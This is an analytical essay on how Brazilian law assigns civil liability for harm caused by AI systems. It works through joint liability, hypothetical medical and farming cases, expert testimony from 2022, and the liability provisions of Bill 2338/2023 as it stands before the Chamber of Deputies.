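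An AI scheme would probably be harder to run than DPVAT. Every car has a number plate and a yearly licence, so the state could easily collect the premium. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system on servers abroad, and it is not obvious whether to charge per copy, per customer or per company. Even if legislators solved that problem, they would still need to stop a future government from setting the levy to zero. Medon leaves the financing to public policy, which failed in the case of DPVAT.

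## Who in the AI value chain should pay the victim?

Brazil has neither compulsory insurance nor a compensation fund for AI damage, so victims have to recover their losses from the AI system's value chain, meaning the people and companies that develop, make, supply, deploy or operate it. When several of them contributed to the harm, whether the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them depends mainly on whether the victim counts as a consumer.

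### Consumers and other victims

Under the Consumer Protection Code, the companies in the chain are jointly liable to the consumer, even without a contract. Article 12 names the manufacturer, producer, builder and importer. A retailer shares this liability only if the consumer cannot easily identify the manufacturer, or if the retailer stored the product badly. A company that pays and then seeks recourse must prove how much each of the others contributed to the harm.

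Tepedino and colleagues describe a narrower rule outside consumer law. People who together cause harm outside a contract are jointly liable for it, but a company in the supply chain is jointly liable only if someone proves that it contributed to the harm. For breach of contract, each party is liable only for its own part in the breach unless the contract provides otherwise.

A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have known about the defect when the product went on sale. Brazilian writers disagree about whether this "development risk" is a defence. In 2020 the Superior Court of Justice rejected it in a case about a medicine, holding that the defect had existed since the product was designed, even though nobody could see it. Tepedino and colleagues expect the same result for AI if the court keeps this view. That would matter a great deal for systems that learn, because their makers often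 cannot predict what they will do.

### A missed cancer

In one scenario from the conference questionnaire, an AI diagnostic system misses an early, treatable cancer on a patient's scan, and the delay causes serious complications. Tepedino and colleagues would apply the Consumer Protection Code. The hospital can be strictly liable for failing to ensure that its technology was safe and effective, and the system's suppliers can be liable if it was defective or unsuitable. The doctor is liable only if the patient proves fault.

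Suppose the patient's losses come to R$900,000. The software was defective, the hospital never tested it on its own scanners, and the radiologist was careful. Suppose also that a court would put half the responsibility on the developer, a third on the hospital and a sixth on the company that imported the software. These figures are invented.

The radiologist owes nothing. The patient can claim the full R$900,000 from the hospital, which is the easiest defendant to find. The hospital can then recover R$450,000 from the developer and R$150,000 from the importer.

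Article 283 of the Civil Code divides a bankrupt company's share equally among the remaining joint debtors, including the one that paid the victim. If the developer has no money, the hospital and the importer each bear another R$225,000. Tepedino and colleagues do not discuss this situation.

| Party | Final cost if all can pay | Final cost if the developer is bankrupt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developer | R$450,000 | R$0 |
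| Hospital | R$300,000 | R$525,000 |
| Importer | R$150,000 | R$375,000 |
| Patient | R$0 | R$0 |
| Total | R$900,000 | R$900,000 |

If each company owed only its own share, the patient would lose R$450,000. Joint liability prevents this, but the importer pays two and a half times its share because another company failed. Joint liability seems fair to the hospital, which chose the software and could have asked the developer for proof of insurance, while the patient probably never knew who wrote it. It is harder to defend for a minor supplier that had no say in choosing the developer and couldn't check its finances. Still, somebody has to bear the loss, and even the minor supplier contributed to it.

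### The flooded farm again

A farmer whose AI irrigation system floods the fields would struggle to prove fault under Article 186, but may not have to. Tepedino and colleagues treat this as a case of strict liability, under either the Consumer Protection Code or Article 931 of the Civil Code, which makes businesses liable for harm caused by products they put into circulation.

In their account, a consumer is someone who acquires a product for non-professional use. A large farm that grows crops for sale would not normally qualify, though the Superior Court of Justice sometimes extends the Code to small businesses in a weak position. Tepedino and colleagues think that, under Article 931, only the manufacturer of the defective system is liable in principle.

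Suppose the flood destroys crops worth R$2 million. The farmer can claim all of it from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the farmer has to look for someone else who contributed to the harm, such as the company that supplied the soil data used to train the system. The farmer would get nothing from the supplier without proving that bad data helped cause the flood, and would also need a legal ground for holding the supplier liable, such as negligence. With both, the farmer could probably claim the full R$2 million from the supplier, even if the supplier was responsible for only a quarter of the harm. The supplier would then bear the manufacturer's R$1.5 million share as well as its own R$500,000.

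A family that used the same system to water its own vegetable garden could also have claimed from the importer. Businesses can negotiate guarantees and insure their crops, which is an argument for treating them differently. But few Brazilian farms have crop insurance, and a farmer is hardly better able than a family to find out which company's data or code went wrong.

### When nobody knows which company did it

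The questionnaire also asked what happens when some potentially liable parties are unknown or insolvent, and whether AI calls for a different approach. Tepedino and colleagues answer with the doctrine of alternative causation. If a victim can show that a member of a particular group caused the harm, but not which member, a court can hold the whole group jointly liable.

Their example is a patient in Rio de Janeiro who had operations at more than one hospital and caught a mycobacterial infection. Nobody could establish which hospital was the source. In June 2019 the state court held the hospitals jointly liable, so the patient did not lose the case for lack of that proof.

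The victim must still prove that the harm came from the group's activity. Suppose two AI systems from different companies read the same scan. One marks a tumour, the other reports nothing, and the hospital discharges the patient because of the wrong result. If the hospital has since lost the record of which system made the mistake, the patient could use alternative causation against both companies. It would be much harder to use against the contributors to an open-source model, since hundreds of people may have changed the code. Tepedino and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult because the roles of those involved in open-source systems are often unclear.

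Alternative causation helps with insolvency only if at least one member of the group has money. If the sole manufacturer is bankrupt, or nobody can tell who made the robot, the victim is still unpaid. Medon had considered insurance and funds for these cases in 2019 and 2020, but he and his co-authors mention neither in this report. This is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because the report has four authors and mainly describes how Brazilian courts would apply existing law. Still, they could have proposed insurance or a fund in response to the question about changing the approach for AI, and they did not.

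### Four answers at the hearing of 2022

Four civil lawyers gave evidence on liability at the hearing of 13 May 2022, which Medon opened by putting the full reparation of victims first. One of the bills before the commission favoured fault-based liability for those who develop and operate AI. According to the transcript published by the Senado Federal, all four speakers opposed that rule, but for different reasons.

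Nelson Rosenvald argued that when it is unclear whether the designer, the trainer or the seller of a system is to blame, strict liability lets the victim claim from them jointly and postpones the dispute about fault until they seek recourse from one another. He said that only strict liability could do this, which goes a little too far, since people who carelessly cause the same harm can also be jointly liable. But the victim would first have to prove that each of them was careless, which makes such cases hard to win. Rosenvald also proposed adding a list of high-risk activities to the general rule in Article 927, to limit judges' discretion. Legislators would update the list as the technology developed.

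Gisela Sampaio, a UERJ professor and a lawyer for some insurers, argued that the law should distinguish the makers of a system from its users. She would choose strict liability for makers if she had to pick one rule. She thought a single rule for users was impossible, and compared the owner of a fully self-driving car with a doctor who uses an app that recommends treatments. The Superior Court of Justice already holds car owners jointly and strictly liable when a borrower drives carelessly, so she expected courts to treat owners of self-driving cars similarly. The doctor makes the final decision about treatment and should be liable for fault, without being able to blame the app. Her comparison is a good reason to doubt any single rule for all "operators".

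Anderson Schreiber compared a single regime for AI to a single regime for every technique in medicine. He said AI is a tool, and the rule should depend on the activity in which people use it. Supervising Medon's research had taught him how many questions one car accident can raise, such as whether the victim was the driver, a pedestrian or someone in another car, and whether that car was autonomous too. A statute that answered such questions would be useful, but the answers would take up too much of a bill meant to set general principles. When asked whether the bill should deal with civil liability, he said there was "no way" it should.

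Caitlin Mulholland argued that proving fault is too hard for a victim who cannot see inside an AI system, and that Article 927 already provides for strict liability. Medon asked the panel whether strict liability would discourage innovation. Mulholland replied that people had predicted the same of the Consumer Protection Code in 1990, but industry kept developing new products. That is encouraging, though nobody can know what companies would have built without the Code.

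Medon also asked whether compulsory insurance or supplementary funds would be an adequate solution, and what advantages and problems they might have. Mulholland, who supported them most clearly, considered compulsory insurance well suited to the risks of AI and thought that those who benefit from developing and using the systems should pay for it. She also pointed to Brazil's existing consumer and environmental funds, and said that collective lawsuits by public prosecutors could finance a new compensation fund. Schreiber had advocated insurance and funds for years, but wanted to know who would contribute, who would manage the money, and whether a policy should cover the victim's own losses or the liability of the person who caused them. Sampaio called insurance the way forward but shared Schreiber's doubts about who would run a fund.

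The speakers therefore supported insurance in principle but thought the debate in Brazil was not yet mature enough for detailed rules. Mulholland went further and called it harmful to include anything about liability in the bill.

### The commission's three articles

The commission did not follow this advice. Its draft, which became the original text of Bill 2338/2023, covered liability in Articles 27 to 29. According to Tepedino and colleagues, Article 27 required a supplier or operator that caused harm to repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. Liability was strict for systems of high or excessive risk. For other systems, the draft presumed fault unless the defendant disproved it.

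Article 28 released suppliers and operators from liability if they proved that they had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. It also released them if the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an external event beyond their control. Article 29 left consumer cases to the Consumer Protection Code.

The commission made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable in proportion to their contribution to the harm. The European Parliament's 2020 draft was similar, but it made operators jointly liable. Under a literal reading of the commission's rule, a company responsible for 25% of a R$1 million loss would owe the victim R$250,000, and the victim would bear the share of any bankrupt company. Consumers would have avoided this because of Article 29. A court might also have read "in proportion to their contribution" as a rule about how the companies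 divide the loss among themselves, which would have left them jointly liable to the victim. The second reading fits better with full reparation, but the first is closer to the wording.

### The Senate's return to the existing codes

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, replaced these articles before the Senate voted in December 2024. In *Complementação de Voto*, the committee version of the new text, Article 35 applies the Consumer Protection Code to consumer cases, and Article 36 applies the Civil Code and special statutes to other cases. A judge choosing between fault-based and strict liability must consider how autonomous and how risky the system is, and whether existing law already has a rule for the parties involved. This is much closer to what Schreiber and Mulholland had recommended, although the bill still has a chapter on liability.

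Tepedino and colleagues cite both versions of the bill, which can mislead a reader. Their answer on self-driving cars relies on the exemptions in the commission's Article 28, but Article 28 in Gomes's version is about publishing impact assessments. His liability chapter lists no exemptions, so defendants would have to rely on those in the existing codes.

The Senate text no longer ties strict liability to each company's contribution and leaves the existing rules on joint liability in place. The farmer whose land flooded would still depend mainly on the manufacturer for compensation. The reversed burden of proof in Article 37 might help, because it can apply to any requirement of liability, including causation. A judge could therefore require the data supplier to prove that its data did not contribute to the flood. If the supplier could not prove this, the farmer would have a second company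 to claim from. It is uncertain how far judges would go, since the farmer might first need some evidence connecting the supplier to the system.

Neither the commission's three articles nor the liability chapter in Gomes's version requires insurance or creates a compensation fund. Medon and his co-authors comment only briefly on the Senate text. They say it adopted their own approach, in which the AI's function determines which existing rule applies. Their comment is favourable in tone, but it does not show what Medon himself thinks about the absence of insurance.

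### Waiting for the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies has yet to vote on the bill. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report and Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

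The bill was still stalled on 23 November, after the elections, and the newspaper column *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) blamed a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) reported that on 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess begins on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. That leaves little time for the AI bill this year. The Chamber could still add compulsory insurance or a fund, but the Senate would then have to vote on the changes.
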